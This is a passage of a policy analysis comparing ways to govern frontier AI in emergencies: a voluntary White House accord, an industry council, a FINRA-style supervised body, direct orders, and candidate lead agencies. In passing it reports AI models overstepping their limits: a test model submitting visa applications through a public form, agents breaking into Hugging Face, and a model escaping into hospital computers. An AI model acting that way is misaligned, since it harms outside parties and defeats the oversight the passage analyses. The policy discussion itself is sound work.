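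The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over its models' safety | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
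| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt basic standards that the controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene its independent board committee to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline, and the pledges remain voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

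An auditor who finds a dangerous model can report it to the company's board, but the accord does not let anyone outside the company stop it. In the invented example, the audits would help the developer learn whether the chance of danger is 1% or 10%, but they would not change its reasons to keep going at 10%. They could still help, because a director who has read a bad report may worry about being blamed later, and some developers will want to do the right thing anyway.

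The task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has taken a firmer tone on accidents. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The task force then told AI companies that they must report and fix such incidents as a matter of national security. Its statement named no penalty for noncompliance, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

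The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

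### How the three designs compare

| | Chief executives' council | Regulator or supervised industry body | Direct orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for sharing news and removing obstacles | Slow to create, and fast in an emergency only if its rules allow a stop before an appeal | Fast once officials know what to order |
| Expertise | High, because the companies built the models | High if it can match the industry's pay | Thin, unless officials have already tested the model |
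| Fairness among rivals | Poor, because members would judge competitors | Better, if outsiders hold most of the seats | Depends on the officials in charge |
| Accountability | Mostly to the members themselves | To a board, a government agency and the courts | To voters and the courts, often after the event |
| Power to make a company stop | None | As much as Congress grants | Considerable, within the law officials use |

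A council is the easiest design to set up, and the accord has already produced something like one. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. At the December meeting, companies and officials also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Utility executives also agree on a public message during their calls after a storm.

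The council could also hold regular calls, which might have given OpenAI and Hugging Face the routine for comparing evidence that they lacked in July. For this to work, its members would need to include companies like Hugging Face, which host models and are affected by accidents, as well as the companies that build the models.

But a council could not safely vote to stop a member's model. The other members would gain from the stop, as the example shows, and a court might treat their agreement as an illegal restriction on output. The council could instead pass its concerns to an official with the authority to act.

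### Could an AI council form under ANCHOR-CI?

AI developers could probably form a coordinating council like the electricity sector's, though neither they nor CISA seems to have announced one. ANCHOR-CI, the framework that replaced CIPAC in July 2026, provides for industry councils in addition to a council for each infrastructure sector, so developers might not need the government to declare AI a sector of its own. The council's meetings with officials would be exempt from the open-meeting law, so members could discuss an unreleased model's abilities without the public or a foreign intelligence service listening in.

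The framework gives AI companies no liability protection, and it exempts their meetings from open-meeting law but not from antitrust law. Companies that already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow their products would want both liability protection and an antitrust exemption. CISA's control over membership might help, though, because the agency could add smaller developers and independent experts that the largest companies would leave out.

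An AI council would have a precedent in the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security had until March 2025. Its members included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It advised the department but had no part in running emergency responses. The department closed it at the same time as CIPAC, so an AI council would depend on continued political support, as the ESCC's private meetings did.

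### A FINRA for AI

Most of the recent proposals are for something stronger than a council. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms must join and pay for it. NERC does a similar job for the high-voltage grid under FERC, so a FINRA for AI would resemble NERC more than the electricity industry's council.

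Thomas proposed such a body in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and on 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for one. Under Google's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

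Hassabis's plan won praise from people who seldom agree, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk. However, Altman and Amodei have their own plans. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that can block a release. Altman wants an international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would use access to models and markets as leverage. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all want outsiders to test the most capable models before release.

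Hassabis wanted the new body running by the end of 2026. In December the industry has the accord instead.

### Would the companies capture it?

The obvious objection is that the largest developers would pay for the body and write its rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford the lawyers and security teams that a demanding approval process requires, but a start-up may not be able to, so a safety rule could protect the biggest companies from competition. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid for the ratings on the securities they sold.

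As safeguards, Thomas proposes that independent members outnumber industry members by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry. New independent members would need the support of both groups. Developers would elect the industry members, so no company would have a guaranteed seat. The supervising agency would decide which companies the rules cover. At first, they would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold few models meet.

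Thomas would charge computing providers a fee, which they would pass on to all their customers, so that no single developer controls the budget. This would dilute developers' influence less than it seems to, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell much of the computing power and also build models. Nguyen and colleagues go further and would not let industry money fund the writing of standards. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, but independent institutions would run the tests.

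These safeguards would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it. Nguyen and colleagues note that a board's independent members can drift towards the industry's view. Still, an ordinary agency also depends on the industry for expertise, and struggles to hire people who could earn far more at a developer. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's salary, which Congress is unlikely to approve for a civil servant.

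### Could it make anyone comply?

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes the other main objection, that a standard companies can ignore is only a suggestion. The White House accord is open to the same criticism. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries comply largely because those that don't are blacklisted and cut off from financial markets.

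Supporters of a supervised body have a good reply, but it depends on Congress passing a law. The law could require every frontier developer to join and let the supervising agency punish companies, as well as the body itself if it failed to enforce its rules. Thomas adds that developers would want their competitors inspected. That is plausible, since the rivalry that discourages a company from lending staff also gives it a reason to report a competitor that cuts corners.

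Thomas suggests that, before Congress acts, the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which could give the companies some antitrust protection while they draft testing guidelines. The government could then buy AI only from developers that follow the guidelines. A company with little government business could still refuse, and the agreement would take time to arrange, as the one for medical supplies did during the pandemic.

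The tests may not be good enough yet. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science for measuring what frontier models can do, and that a model can change after it passes a test. They suggest certifying how a company monitors its models and giving less weight to any single set of test results. A body that held unreleased models from every leading developer would also be a prime target for spies.

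Even a well-designed body would be slow in an emergency. In Thomas's design, most disputes lead to a settlement aimed at fixing the problem, and a company can appeal a formal decision to the board, then the supervising agency, then a federal court. That process is reasonable for a dispute about missing tests but would not work when a model has escaped. The rules would need a separate emergency power under which a company stops first and appeals later, as a utility does when a reliability coordinator orders it to cut off customers.

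The body would also have to cover unreleased models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a review 30 days before release might have come too late. Thomas would also test models that developers use only internally.

### The case for direct orders

The government can give a direct order to a company that has joined no council and signed no accord. It can do so before Congress passes a new law, provided an existing law applies. Officials can also consider harm to people who are neither developers nor customers, who suffer most of the harm in the invented example.

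The electricity sector's experience gives reasons to use this power sparingly. DOE kept renewing its Campbell orders despite losing in court, and a similar series of short orders could keep an AI model offline for a year on weak evidence. Officials who had never tested a model would have to learn about it during the emergency, as the Army Corps had to learn Puerto Rico's grid. An administration could also use safety orders to punish a developer it disliked or favour one it liked.

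Direct orders are therefore best as a backup, with a published threshold, a short time limit and a quick hearing before a neutral judge. Without an order, though, the company decides for itself, and an owner that bears a fifth of the harm will often wait too long to act. Until a supervised body exists, a flawed order may be better than none. The companies should lead in finding the cause and repairing the damage because they know the systems, but they should not have the final say over whether a dangerous model keeps running.

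### Which agency would play the Energy Department's part?

DOE knows the utilities, meets their chief executives through the ESCC and can issue emergency orders, but no agency does all three for AI. Most of the drawbacks below come from Thomas's review of possible supervisors.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Already meets the six companies and reports to the president | Has no known legal power to compel them |
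| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Already tests models before release | Belongs to a standards agency that does not regulate, in a department that promotes industry |
| SEC | Has the most experience of supervising industry bodies | Lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge cyber and biological threats |
| Federal Trade Commission | Already polices companies' conduct | Carries political baggage, and companies may be slow to admit failures to it |
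| CISA | Runs ANCHOR-CI | Was still filling hundreds of vacancies in September 2026 |
| DOE | Has worked with the ESCC for over a decade | Is not used to regulating, and might treat AI as an energy question |
| A new agency | Starts with no competing mission | Needs an act of Congress and could take years |

The task force is in charge for now. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). These leaders can get a chief executive on the phone quickly. But a developer that reports an accident to the task force is also telling the head of an agency that might investigate it, and its lawyers will take that into account. DOE mostly avoids this problem with utilities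 because FERC and the state commissions do most of the regulating.

The Commerce Department is probably the best permanent choice. It houses CAISI, whose staff can test models, and it administers the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. Thomas would move CAISI's testing out of the standards agency and build it into a full supervisor within the department. The usual argument for an independent agency is weaker now that the president can remove such agencies' leaders at will. Commerce tends to promote industry, which is a drawback and makes a strong independent majority on any industry body's board more important.

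Whichever agency leads will need help from the others. The State Department learned of the visa applications because they used its form. An AI's escape into hospital computers would involve health officials and the FBI. Michael's reporting system could give AI developers a single point of contact, as the government's energy council does for utilities, if the official who receives a warning can quickly reach someone with the power to act on it.
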